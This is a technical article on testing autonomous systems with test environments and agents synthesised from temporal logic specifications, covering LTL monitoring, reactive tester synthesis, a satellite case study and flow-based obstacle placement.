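# Testing autonomous systems with environment agents synthesised from temporal safety specifications

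## Autonomous systems, environments and temporal specifications

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses actions based on what it senses, without a person deciding each step. Driverless cars, warehouse robots, drones and many spacecraft are examples. Engineers test these systems before deploying them, and each test needs an environment, which can include obstacles, other vehicles, pedestrians and sometimes a faulty signal. Engineers design most test environments by hand, but an algorithm can also generate them from a temporal specification, which is a formula stating what the system must always or eventually do.

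The system under test is the machine, or part of a machine, whose behaviour the tester wants to check. The test environment is everything around it that the tester controls. *Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems* (Graebener, Badithela and colleagues, 2024) describes test environments built from static obstacles, which stay in place throughout the test; reactive obstacles, which come and go as the system moves; and test agents, which move around and follow their own strategies. The tester also has a test objective, unknown to the system, which is a situation to bring about, such as a robot running low on fuel.

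### Why fixed scripts fail

Hand-designed tests can be very good. Badithela's thesis chapter *Automated Test Synthesis via Network Flows* describes a parking test from the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars. The organisers placed barriers and parked cars so that a competitor could not pull straight into its space and had to reverse and correct its angle several times. Static obstacles were enough for this test because the difficulty was geometric.

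A fixed list of inputs is not enough when a test depends on when the system acts. *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of traffic lights where a farm road meets a highway. A sensor reports whether a car is waiting on the farm road, and a camera must photograph any car that races off as its light turns green. To test the camera, the tester must simulate a car that is present when the light changes and gone one step later. But the specification only requires the light to turn green at some point after a car arrives. Two correct controllers may switch the light at different moments, so no list of inputs written in advance is sure to work on both. The paper instead uses a tester that responds to the lights. It keeps the farm road empty until the highway light is green, then reports a waiting car until the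 farm road light is green, then removes the car.

Tests generated by a model checker, a program that exhaustively searches a model of the system, can have the same weakness. Graebener and colleagues point out that if the tester replays one predicted run and the real system departs from it, the result is inconclusive.

*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) took eight rules from Virginia's traffic law, each with a precondition (the situation in which the rule applies) and a postcondition (what the car must then do). If the situation never arises, the car complies only trivially and the tester learns nothing. Fixed sets of scenarios tend to produce the situation in one or two ways out of many, and random traffic may not produce it at all. STADA derives starting scenes and routes from the precondition. In simulation it produced 12 of 15 physically possible variants, against 5 for the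 best alternative, which was random traffic with ten times as many vehicles. One of its failures involved a rule about overtaking in the opposing lane. STADA planned the route, but neither driving program under test followed it, because they had not been trained to overtake that way. Deriving the environment from the specification therefore does not guarantee that the system will enter the situation.

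### The crossing example

A vehicle starts in cell 0 of a row of cells numbered 0 to 4, with a pedestrian crossing at cell 2. At each step the pedestrian, who is the test agent, chooses the kerb or the crossing. The vehicle sees this choice and then either waits or advances one cell. A record of the run lists both positions at the end of each step. The vehicle must never be in cell 2 while the pedestrian is on the crossing, and its mission is to reach cell 4.

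The vehicle can always avoid a violation because it sees the pedestrian before moving. It waits in cell 1 while the crossing is occupied, and drives on if the pedestrian steps out when the vehicle is already in cell 2. If both chose their moves at the same time, the pedestrian could step out just as the vehicle entered, so the vehicle could guarantee safety only by never crossing.

A simple correct controller advances from cell 1 as soon as it sees a clear crossing, and advances from cells 0, 2 and 3 at every step. The faulty controller differs only in cell 1, where it waits for two clear looks in a row. It also counts interruptions, in which a clear look is followed by an occupied one, and at the step after the fifth interruption it advances without looking. An engineer might write this rule to prevent a pedestrian who keeps stepping on and off the crossing from holding the vehicle up for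 ever. The shortest run that ends in a violation takes twelve steps.

| Step | Pedestrian | Vehicle's cell after its move | Interruptions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kerb | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | kerb | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | crossing | 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 9 | kerb, then crossing, three times over | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | kerb | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | crossing | 1 | 5 |
| 12 | crossing | 2 (violation) | 5 |

A pedestrian who tosses a fair coin at every step has only a 1 in 64 chance of producing such a run, because a clear look must be followed by an occupied one five times in a row, and the crossing must be occupied again when the vehicle sets off. A pedestrian who strictly alternates doesn't produce one either, because that pedestrian is back on the kerb at step 12 and the blind advance does no harm.

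Replaying the twelve choices in the table as a fixed script can miss the fault if the vehicle's timing changes. For example, if a new software version pauses for one step in cell 0, the vehicle reaches cell 1 a step late, meets only four interruptions before the script ends, and passes the test with the fault still in place. A pedestrian who starts the same sequence when the vehicle arrives in cell 1 exposes the fault in both versions.

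Something similar has happened on public roads. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, cars that were yielding to a school bus could drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The software included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses, and in these encounters it classified the waiting car as an obstruction. The feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only after a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo knew of twelve related traffic citations and no collisions.

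Incidents continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it sent a remote human assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The immediate triggers differ, but in both cases the car yielded at first and went wrong later, so a test that ended once the car had yielded would have recorded a pass. For the Austin case, the tester also has to decide whether to treat the assistant as part of the system under test or as part of the test environment, free to give wrong answers.

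### Transition systems and traces

An algorithm that generates tests needs a mathematical description of what can happen. For high-level decisions, this is usually a finite transition system, a tuple (S, A, δ, S₀, AP, L). Here S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, δ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and S₀ is the set of initial states. AP is a set of atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in each state, and L labels each state with the propositions that are true in it.

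For the vehicle alone, S is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and A is {wait, advance}, with δ(1, wait) = 1 and δ(1, advance) = 2. L labels cell 2 with "vehicle at 2" and cell 4 with "vehicle at 4". Adding the pedestrian's two positions gives ten joint states.

An execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a trace is the finite prefix of an execution that a tester records in one run. A strategy is a function from the history so far to the next action. A fixed script is a limited strategy whose choice of action depends only on the step number.

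### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, is a language for requirements on such sequences. It adds four main operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). For an infinite sequence s₀s₁s₂… they have these meanings:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds for the sequence that starts at s₁.
- φ U ψ ("until"): there is some j ≥ 0 such that ψ holds from sⱼ onwards, and φ holds from sₖ onwards for every k < j.
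- F φ ("eventually"): short for true U φ, so φ holds at some point.
- G φ ("always"): short for ¬F ¬φ, so φ never fails.

In the crossing example, the safety requirement is G ¬(vehicle at 2 ∧ pedestrian on crossing), and the mission is F (vehicle at 4).

No controller can guarantee both safety and arrival against every pedestrian. If the pedestrian stands on the crossing for ever, a safe vehicle never arrives. A fair specification of the mission therefore needs an assumption about the environment. Nesting the operators gives G F (pedestrian on kerb), which means that the pedestrian is on the kerb infinitely often. The simple correct controller can satisfy G F (pedestrian on kerb) → F (vehicle at 4). A controller that required two clear looks and had no counter could not satisfy it, because a pedestrian who alternates between the kerb and the crossing meets the assumption but blocks the vehicle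 for ever.

Small differences between operators can decide whether a test is possible. One of the Virginia rules in Saha and colleagues' experiments concerns two cars that reach an intersection together. The researchers first wrote it with X, which required both cars to be away from the intersection in one frame of the simulation and at it in the next. At 20 frames a second, no method produced this. When they replaced X with F, STADA produced the situation with gaps of 3 and 8 frames (0.15 and 0.40 seconds) for the two driving programs.

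### Safety, liveness and the verdict on a finite run

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Every run that violates it has a finite prefix, or initial segment, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite prefix can be continued into a run that satisfies it. The crossing's safety requirement is a safety property, and its mission is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of infinite sequences is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so this holds for every property LTL can express.

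Testers need a rule for judging runs that stop. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study a three-valued version of LTL that supplies one. Given a finite trace t and a formula φ, the verdict is

- true, if every infinite continuation of t satisfies φ;
- false, if no infinite continuation of t satisfies φ;
- undecided, otherwise.

A monitor is a program that computes such verdicts while the system runs. One common technique, formula progression, rewrites the formula after each state into what the rest of the run must satisfy. F (vehicle at 4) stays unchanged until the vehicle reaches cell 4, and then becomes "true". The safety formula stays unchanged until the vehicle and the pedestrian meet, and then becomes "false". Amjad and colleagues prove that this procedure gives exactly the three-valued verdicts, provided the monitor can detect when a rewritten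 formula has become trivially true or trivially false.

On the run in the table, the safety verdict is undecided through step 11 and false at step 12. For this formula, the monitor's verdict can never be true because it depends on every conceivable continuation of the run, including ones in which the vehicle rolls back to cell 2. A passed safety test therefore ends with an undecided verdict, however long it lasted. A tester can sometimes rule out a violation using separate knowledge of the system. For example, a tester who knows that the vehicle cannot reverse may conclude, once it is in cell 4, that no violation will follow. The mission verdict, by contrast, is true from the moment the vehicle arrives and can never be false, even if the vehicle has broken down in cell 1.

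A monitor can never reach a verdict on some requirements. Amjad and colleagues show that every finite trace is undecided for G (request → F acknowledgement), because any trace can continue so that every request is acknowledged or so that a last request never is. Requirements of this form are ordinary, and the traffic-light specification contains one, G (car waiting → F farm road green). Bloem and colleagues set this problem aside and rely on the user to judge when a test has run long enough.

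Testers usually get around this in one of two ways. One is to add a deadline, so that the vehicle must reach cell 4 within 40 steps, for example. The requirement is then a safety property, because a finite run can violate it. The other, used by Saha and colleagues, is LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which treats the recorded run as complete, so that anything that has not happened by the end counts as never happening. Amjad and colleagues object that a recording is only the beginning of a behaviour that continues. Their objection seems right for a mission, where LTLf counts a goal that has not yet been reached as a failure. It has less force when the question is whether a given traffic situation occurred during a simulation.

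Computing exact verdicts can also be slow. The problem is PSPACE-complete, as *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) notes, so every known exact method can take time exponential in the size of the formula. Evaluating the formula piece by piece is much faster, but it misses cases where the formula's verdict is certain even though its parts are undecided. For example, F a ∨ F ¬a is known to be true before the run begins, when neither F a nor F ¬a is decided.

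### What the tester knows

Methods also differ in how much the tester must know about the system under test. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls a system a white box if the tester can describe it analytically or in a formal modelling language, and a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about. A grey box lies in between. A large neural network is therefore a black box in practice even to a tester who has all its weights, because it is too complex to reason about.

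At the crossing, a white-box tester has the faulty controller's full state machine and can find the blind advance by reading it. The machine has fifteen states, because cell 1 splits into eleven according to the interruption count and the last look. A grey-box tester knows the five cells and the two actions but not the rule for choosing between them. Graebener and colleagues work at this level, since they need a model of the moves open to the system but no knowledge of its high-level controller. A black-box tester can only choose the pedestrian's moves and watch where the vehicle goes.

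Methods called "black box" also differ in what they need to produce tests. The methods in Corso and colleagues' survey learn about the system by running it, often many times, so they need a working system and a simulator. Bloem and colleagues compute their tests from the specification alone, before anyone has built the system, and can use the same tests on products from several vendors.

### The main approaches and what divides them

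Some methods use reactive synthesis, which automatically constructs a strategy that meets a temporal specification whatever the other side does. It can produce a tester that exposes a chosen class of faults in any implementation, or obstacles and agents that steer the system into a hard situation. Model checking explores a model of the system under every behaviour its environment allows, and returns a violating run if one exists. Falsification searches simulated runs for a violation, often guided by robustness, which measures how close a run came to breaking a requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for real-valued signals. Other work gives test agents continuous motion, with positions and speeds instead of cells and steps.

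The crossing example shows three ways in which these approaches differ. The first is whether the tester must know, or at least suspect, that something like the interruption counter exists to find the fault. The second is whether the pedestrian may do anything that leads to a violation, even when no vehicle could have prevented it. The third is how much the tester can learn about the same software on a real street from whether the vehicle gets past this pedestrian.

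## Synthesising testers that expose faults in any implementation

At the crossing, the fault appears only for certain combinations of the pedestrian's moves and the vehicle's responses. *Testing, Optimization, and Games* (Yannakakis, 2004) describes test generation for such systems as a game in which the tester chooses inputs to reveal faults and the system, as the opponent, chooses outputs to hide them. A good test is then a strategy that wins against every system the tester might face. *Tester versus Bug* (2018) formalises this correspondence by treating the specification as the game board and test cases as strategies, so algorithms for solving games can derive tests.

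Rodríguez, Rubio and Rubio (2026), in *Complexity of adaptive testing in scenarios defined extensionally*, explain that a tester who wants to be certain of finding a fault must allow for the case in which the system's free choices happen to conceal it, so it makes sense to reason as if the software were trying to hide its faults. Their example is the collision avoidance software of a four-wheeled rover. The rover must turn if an obstacle is near and brake if it is far. At an intermediate distance it may do either, but not both at once, because it could overturn. They list three correct versions of the software and ten faulty ones, and ask how few tests will show which group the rover's software belongs to. Two are enough if the tester begins with the intermediate distance. If the rover turns, the tester tries a far obstacle next, and if it brakes, a near one. If it does both or neither, it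 is faulty and needs no second test. A tester who begins with a near obstacle may need all three tests.

Finding a good strategy can be computationally hard. Alur, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *Distinguishing Tests for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Machines*, consider a tester who has a list of finite-state machines and must work out which one is inside a closed box. Deciding whether a fixed sequence of inputs can do this is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether an adaptive strategy can do it is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. Rodríguez and colleagues show that adaptive testing is PSPACE-complete even for systems with no memory, if they can respond to the same input in different ways.

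Both results start from a list of possible systems. An engineer with only a specification can't write such a list, because infinitely many programs satisfy the specification. With reactive synthesis, the engineer can reason about all of them at once.

### Reactive synthesis and realisability

Alonzo Church posed the problem of automatically constructing a circuit from a logical specification in 1957, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied it for LTL in 1989. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) defines the LTL version as a game. The atomic propositions are divided between the environment and the system. At each step, the environment chooses which of its propositions are true, and then the system does the same for its own. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the formula. The formula is realisable if the system has a strategy that wins against every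 environment. Reactive synthesis either constructs such a strategy, usually as a finite-state machine, or reports that none exists.

When the system and its environment can both see all the signals, exactly one of them has a winning strategy. If a formula is unrealisable, there is therefore a single environment that defeats every system. In the crossing example, a pedestrian who never leaves the crossing prevents every system from achieving both safety and arrival.

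Engineers normally use synthesis to construct the system, but Bloem and colleagues use it to construct the tester. Their tester is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine that produces its output before receiving the system's current move. The system is a Mealy machine, which receives the tester's move before producing its own. Likewise, the pedestrian moves before the vehicle.

### One tester for every implementation

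The method takes two formulas. The specification φ describes how a correct system behaves, and the fault model δ describes the faults that the tester should reveal. For example, G ¬p describes an output p that is stuck at false.

Bloem and colleagues assume that programmers mostly get things right, so they picture the system as a correct implementation followed by a fault that corrupts one output, o. They write o' for the value that the correct implementation produces and o for the value that actually comes out. The formula φ[o←o'] is φ with o' in place of every o, so it states that the system would be correct without the fault. The tester T must then enforce the following formula in its run against every system S:

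(φ[o←o'] ∧ δ) → ¬φ

In words, if the underlying system behaves correctly and the fault occurs, the run violates the specification. The researchers call a set of testers universally complete if it reveals every fault in δ, on every output, in every otherwise correct implementation. They prove that one such T for each output is enough.

The traffic-light tester from the previous section shows how a single machine can do this for controllers that nobody has built yet. Let c mean that a car is waiting on the farm road, h and f that the highway and farm road lights are green, and p that the camera takes a picture. The specification has four rules:

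- G (¬f ∨ ¬h): the two lights are never green together.
- G (c → F f): if a car is waiting, the farm road light eventually turns green.
- G (¬c → F h): if no car is waiting, the highway light eventually turns green.
- G ((¬f ∧ X (c ∧ f ∧ X ¬c)) ↔ X X p): the camera takes a picture exactly when a car races off as its light turns green.

Suppose p is stuck at false. The tester begins with c false. The third rule then requires h to become true at some point, and the first rule requires f to be false when it does. The tester then sets c to true and waits for f to become true, which the second rule guarantees. One step after f becomes true, the tester sets c back to false. The fourth rule requires the camera to take a picture at that step. The fault-free value p' is true but the actual p is false, so the run violates φ.

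This argument uses only the four rules, so it holds no matter when a particular controller switches its lights. A controller that never switches them breaks the second or third rule instead. No finite run can prove this violation, so the guarantee holds only if the test runs for long enough.

### How often the fault occurs

Faults can come and go. Bloem and colleagues therefore build δ from a fault kind κ, such as ¬p, and one of four frequencies:

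- F κ: the fault occurs at least once.
- G F κ: it occurs infinitely often.
- F G κ: it is permanent from some point on.
- G κ: it is present at every step.

A fault that satisfies one of these formulas also satisfies those above it in the list. A tester that reveals any fault occurring at least once therefore also reveals more frequent faults. The algorithm works down the list and stops at the first frequency for which a tester exists.

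For the camera, it stops at F G. A tester that returns to its starting state after each picture forces a correct controller to set p to true infinitely often, so it exposes a camera that fails permanently at any point. No tester can do better with this kind of fault, because every correct controller also sets p to false infinitely often. A picture is due only when the farm road light is red at one step and green at the next, so a correct controller never sets p to true at two consecutive steps. To describe a camera that occasionally misses a picture, the fault model has to compare p with p'.

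### The hidden output

The tester can't observe p' to make this comparison, because no such signal exists in the real system. Bloem and colleagues therefore use synthesis with partial information, which constructs a tester that relies only on the signals it can observe but still enforces a formula containing p'.

For many fault models, the hidden signal o' can be eliminated. If δ doesn't mention o', as when an output is stuck at true or false, the condition reduces to δ → ¬φ. If δ fixes o' completely, as in the permanent bit flip G (o' ↔ ¬o), the algorithm can replace o' with ¬o throughout. In both cases, a universally complete set of testers provably exists if and only if the condition holds.

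In other cases the condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The counterexample has one input i and one output o. If i becomes true and stays true, o must also become true and stay true, and o must not be true while i is still false. The fault flips o at least once. A simple tester reveals it by keeping i false until o becomes true, and then setting i to true for good. Any correct system keeps the output before the fault, o', false while i is false, so the flip makes o true too early.

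However, this tester doesn't satisfy the condition, because the condition checks only whether o' obeyed the specification in the actual run, not whether it would have done so in every run. Consider a system that sets o' to true and o to false at every step. The tester waits for o, so i never becomes true and the specification places no constraint on the outputs. Both o and o' then count as correct, although they differ at every step. A correct implementation would never produce this o', because a tester that did set i to true would catch it. The condition therefore admits a system that the definition of universal completeness excludes.

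When the synthesis tool finds no tester, the method may have missed one, or some implementation may remain correct despite the fault. For example, if a specification allows an output to be false for ever, no tester can show that the output is stuck at false. Bloem and colleagues regard such a loose specification as suspicious and suggest that the engineer examine it. To distinguish the two cases, the engineer can repeat the synthesis with o' visible. If the tool still finds no tester, none exists, and the tool can construct an implementation and a fault that prove it.

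A more important limit in practice is that the guarantee covers only faults that appear at the output whatever the inputs have been. Many real faults appear only after a particular input history. In an example the researchers give, an implementation fails only if its input is false at the first step, so a universally complete tester that starts with true never triggers the failure. To address this, they synthesise several testers for the same fault and leave free every input value that the guarantee doesn't need, so that different runs take different paths. This makes finding a history-dependent fault more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

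### The Eu:CROPIS satellite

Bloem and colleagues tried the method on software for Eu:CROPIS, a satellite of the German Aerospace Center. The component they tested handles errors in two control units for the satellite's magnetic torquers, which turn the satellite by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. If this component fails, the mission may be lost. One control unit runs at a time and the other is a backup. After a non-critical error the component may restart the unit or switch to the backup, and after a severe error it must switch. If the backup fails as well, the component puts the satellite into safe mode to wait for help from the ground.

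The LTL specification has six assumptions about the rest of the satellite and 13 guarantees. The researchers considered three outputs: on₁ and off₁, which switch the first unit on and off, and safemode. For each output, they searched for a tester for each of three faults: the signal stuck at false, the signal stuck at true, and a bit flip. All nine searches succeeded, and the testers have three or four states.

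| Output | Stuck at false | Stuck at true | Bit flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| on₁ | F G, 1,200 s | G F, 438 s | G F, 26,000 s |
| off₁ | F G, 517 s | F G, 753 s | F G, 98,900 s |
| safemode | F G, 934 s | G F, 169 s | G F, 13,100 s |

The table gives the lowest frequency at which a tester exists and how long it took to synthesise on one processor core. Testers for bit flips took longest, up to 27 hours, because bit flips were the only faults that needed partial information.

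To expose safemode stuck at false, the tester signals a non-critical error from whichever unit is running, waits for the component to switch that unit off, and signals another error as soon as a unit is running again. The guarantees don't allow the component to restart the same unit for ever or to switch back from the backup, so a correct component must eventually enter safe mode.

To see whether the testers also find faults they weren't designed for, the researchers made small changes to the C++ program, such as deleting a line or replacing "and" with "or". They discarded the altered programs, or mutants, that didn't compile, crashed or still satisfied the specification, which left 73. The synthesised testers, running for 80 steps each, detected 52 of these (71.2%). Eleven of the 73 could violate the specification only if a command to switch off a unit failed, a failure the assumptions rule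 out. Excluding those eleven, the testers detected 50 of 62, or about 81%.

Random inputs killed 46 of the 73 mutants (63%) in 100 steps and 69 (94.5%) in 10,000. Continuing to 100,000 steps killed no more. The synthesised testers killed three mutants that random inputs missed, so the two methods together killed 72 (98.6%). In these three, the fault appears only after a non-critical error, a shutdown and a restart have occurred in turn several times, before a severe error or a reset. Random inputs are very unlikely to produce that sequence. The surviving mutant involved a timeout that wasn't in the specification.

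The step budgets were unequal, so these scores don't show which method is more efficient. The synthesised suite had up to four testers for each of the nine cases, and each tester ran for 80 steps. That is up to 2,880 steps, far more than the shorter random run and far fewer than the longer ones. With only one tester per case, or 720 steps, the suite still killed between 49 and 51 mutants. The study reports no random run of similar length. It shows that random testing finds more faults overall when it is practical to run many steps. The best evidence for synthesis is the three extra mutants, which random testing missed even with 100,000 steps.

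The testers for outputs stuck at false took about 44 minutes to synthesise and killed all 52 mutants by themselves. The testers for bit flips took the longest to synthesise, at more than 38 hours, and contributed the least, killing only seven mutants that the stuck-at-false testers also killed.

The researchers counted a mutant as killed if any of its outputs differed from the original program's on the same inputs. This probably overstates how well both methods find faults, because the specification often allows more than one response and a different output need not violate it. A tester with no correct program to compare against would have to rely on the specification, and might notice fewer of these faults.

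### The cost of synthesis and newer tools

Synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, with or without partial information. In the worst case, the running time grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. One source of this growth is the usual first step of translating the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine that reads a sequence and checks whether it satisfies the formula. The automaton may have doubly exponentially many states, and the tool then has to solve a game played on it. Bloem and colleagues argue that specifications are usually small enough for this to be tolerable. Their own running times support this claim better for stuck-at faults than for bit flips.

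Synthesis tools have improved a good deal since that study, and some can produce testers directly. When a fault model doesn't mention o', the tester has to enforce δ → ¬φ. It can do so exactly when δ ∧ φ is unrealisable, meaning that no system can guarantee both δ and φ. The tester is then the environment's winning strategy in the synthesis game for δ ∧ φ. Any synthesis tool that returns the environment's strategy for an unrealisable formula can therefore produce testers for stuck-at faults without modification.

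SemML 2.0 is such a tool. It builds the automaton piece by piece, uses machine learning to guess which pieces matter, and checks whether the part built so far is enough to decide the game. A bad guess slows it down but doesn't make the answer wrong. Křetínský and colleagues ran it on 1,585 specifications from SYNTCOMP 2025, an annual competition for synthesis tools, with 30 minutes for each. It produced a state machine for 1,391 of them, against 1,314 for Strix and 1,204 for ltlsynt, two earlier winners. All the tools solved 924 of the specifications in under ten seconds, so the differences come from the other 661.

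*Natural Synthesis* (2026) replaces the game solver with a large reasoning model. The model reads the specification and writes either a circuit that satisfies it or an environment strategy that shows it to be unrealisable. A model checker verifies the answer, and if it is wrong, the model receives a counterexample and tries again. With up to two corrections, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of 1,586 competition problems (92%), while ltlsynt had won the 2025 competition with 1,297 (82%). Of the 1,392 problems that GPT-5.5 solved at the first attempt, 752 were unrealisable, so its answer to each was an environment strategy, which is what a tester is. Engineers can trust a tester that passes the model checker, but after a failed search they still do not know whether one exists.

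In *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that synthesises strategies for specifications that must be satisfied within some finite prefix. This suits a tester meant to cause a definite safety violation. The program solves the game while constructing the automaton, and it outperformed existing tools on their benchmarks.

These results are only indirect evidence of how long a satellite tester would take to synthesise today, because the competition problems are not testing problems. SemML 2.0 and the competition problems are also limited to settings where both sides can observe every signal, which excludes bit flips that come and go. That exclusion would have made no difference in the Eu:CROPIS study.

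### Forcing the five interruptions

Like the three mutants that random testing missed, the interruption counter at the crossing has a fault that appears only after the same short sequence has occurred several times. To apply the method, let the output a be the vehicle's command to advance, and let φ be the safety requirement together with the mission, under the assumption that the pedestrian is on the kerb infinitely often.

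Tests based on standard fault models do not catch the faulty controller. If a is stuck at true, a pedestrian who stands on the crossing from the start exposes the fault at step 2, when the vehicle drives from cell 1 into cell 2. If a is stuck at false, a pedestrian who stays on the kerb exposes the fault, since the vehicle never arrives. Each pedestrian exposes the corresponding stuck-at fault in every implementation of φ. But the faulty controller passes both tests, because neither pedestrian lets it see a clear crossing and then steps onto it.

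The fault model therefore has to describe the counter. Let δ state that the vehicle advances at the step after the fifth interruption, whatever the pedestrian does. This formula doesn't mention a fault-free output, so the tester has to enforce δ → ¬φ. No tester can do this, because the simple correct controller crosses at its first clear look and is never interrupted, so it satisfies δ trivially and also satisfies φ. Since the condition is exact for this kind of fault model, no tester is guaranteed to expose the fault, as no pedestrian can force five interruptions on every correct vehicle.

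Suppose the engineers add the two-look rule to φ, so that a vehicle may leave cell 1 only at the second of two clear looks in a row. They must also change the mission, because otherwise φ is unrealisable: the alternating pedestrian can block every vehicle that obeys the rule. Any tester would then count as universally complete, since there would be no correct vehicles. Bloem and colleagues' procedure checks whether φ is realisable before it starts. One mission that works is G F (kerb ∧ X kerb) → F (vehicle at 4), which assumes that the pedestrian stays on the kerb for two steps in a row infinitely often.

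With these changes a tester exists. The pedestrian waits on the kerb until the vehicle is in cell 1, then alternates between giving it one clear look and stepping onto the crossing. A vehicle that never reaches cell 1 fails its mission. A vehicle that leaves at the single clear look breaks the two-look rule, and one that leaves while the crossing is occupied breaks the safety requirement. Any other vehicle meets five interruptions in ten steps. If it has the fault, it then advances without two clear looks, which violates φ even if the crossing is empty. The pedestrian can stay on the crossing for one more step after the fifth interruption so that the faulty vehicle advances while the crossing is occupied.

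δ doesn't need to give the exact threshold of five. If it specifies only that the counter acts after some number of interruptions up to 20, the same alternating pedestrian exposes the counter within 41 steps of the vehicle's arrival in cell 1. But someone has to suspect a counter and write it into δ. Another drawback of the stricter specification is that it counts a vehicle as faulty even if it crosses safely the first time it sees that the way is clear. Giving implementers more freedom in the specification, however, reduces what a tester can force an implementation to reveal.

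A tester can also give up the guarantee and rely on the system to cooperate. *Requirement-Based Testing* (Sankur, Jéron and colleagues, 2024) computes the states from which the tester can force its goal. For other states, it computes inputs that bring the goal closer if the system responds in the right way. Under the original crossing specification, a clear look is such an input, because the vehicle may drive on, but if it waits, the pedestrian can interrupt it. The faulty controller always waits, so a pedestrian aiming for five interruptions would get them even without a two-look rule in the specification.

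Sankur and colleagues use these inputs to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many runs and returns to the promising ones. The search relies on the guidance less over time, so poor guidance can delay convergence but not prevent it. In experiments on two distributed algorithms and a planning problem, the guided search reached its goals faster than the unguided version. The method requires a deterministic system that the tester can reset at any time, which is easier in a simulator than with a real vehicle on a test track.

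## Synthesising obstacles and agents that steer the system into a hard situation

Bloem and colleagues' method can expose the interruption counter at the crossing only if an engineer suspects a counter and writes it into the fault model. Graebener and colleagues argue that fault models suit a single component but become intractable for failures of a whole robot that involve many outputs at once. In their method, the engineer instead specifies a test objective, such as getting the robot low on fuel while it is still far from its goal. An algorithm then places obstacles or moves a test agent so that every run in which the robot completes its mission also passes through that situation.

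The tester is therefore neither an opponent nor a helper. A well-designed robot works towards its goal, and the tester has to leave it a way to get there. But the robot is not given the test objective, so the tester cannot rely on it to meet that objective unprompted.

Richard Murray's research group at Caltech developed the method in three steps. The first, in 2021, used static obstacles. The second used a game between the tester and the robot, and the third, in 2024, used an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle.

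### Waypoints and static obstacles

*Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (Badithela and Murray, 2021) starts from a directed graph whose nodes are the robot's states and whose edges are its possible moves. The engineer names a goal and a list of waypoints, each a single node. The algorithm then deletes edges to represent obstacles until every path to the goal visits the waypoints in order.

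Deleting too many edges makes a poor test, because a robot with only one path left has no decisions to make. Badithela and Murray measure the remaining freedom by maximum flow. If each edge can carry one unit, the maximum flow between two nodes is the largest number of paths between them that share no edge. A test graph is "minimally constrained" if the flow through the whole sequence of waypoints is as large as possible. The algorithm chooses the deletions by repeatedly solving an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and whole-number variables. Badithela and Murray proved that the algorithm always finds a minimally constrained test graph under their assumptions, one of which is that suitable deletions exist.

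Fixed obstacles are not always enough. In one example, a robot at the first waypoint can go straight to the goal without visiting the second, and no fixed set of obstacles prevents this. Such cases need obstacles that respond to the robot.

### A game over the obstacles

Badithela, Graebener and colleagues added reactive obstacles in *Synthesizing Reactive Test Environments for Autonomous Systems* (2022). In their example, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and has to reach either end. The test objective is F key₁ ∧ F key₂, so the robot must pass through two marked cells on the way.

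Suppose the marked cells lie on opposite sides of the start. If both ends stay open, the robot passes one marked cell and leaves. If the tester permanently closes one end, the robot can leave by the other and still miss a cell. A reactive tester waits until the robot reaches a marked cell, then closes the end beyond it until the robot has visited the other marked cell.

The researchers computed such tests by solving a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower then makes its best reply. The tester leads by choosing which moves to block. The follower, who represents the system, sends as much flow as possible along paths that reach the goal without meeting the test objective. These paths are called bypasses. The tester minimises

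1/F + λB

where F is the flow that passes through the test objective, B is the bypass flow as a proportion of F, and λ sets the penalty for bypasses. (F is a number here, not the operator "eventually".) To keep all the variables continuous, the researchers allowed an edge to be partly cut. They then ignored the partial cuts and checked that no bypass remained.

The game handled reactive obstacles and a wider range of objectives than a list of waypoints, but it was harder to solve than the 2022 paper claimed. Badithela's thesis chapter *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* (2024) corrects that paper's description of the game as convex-concave and efficiently solvable. The largest bypass flow is not a convex function of the cuts, and no known algorithm solves the game in polynomial time. An optimal solution may also leave a bypass open, which defeats the purpose of the test. In practice, the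 approach was too slow for medium-sized examples.

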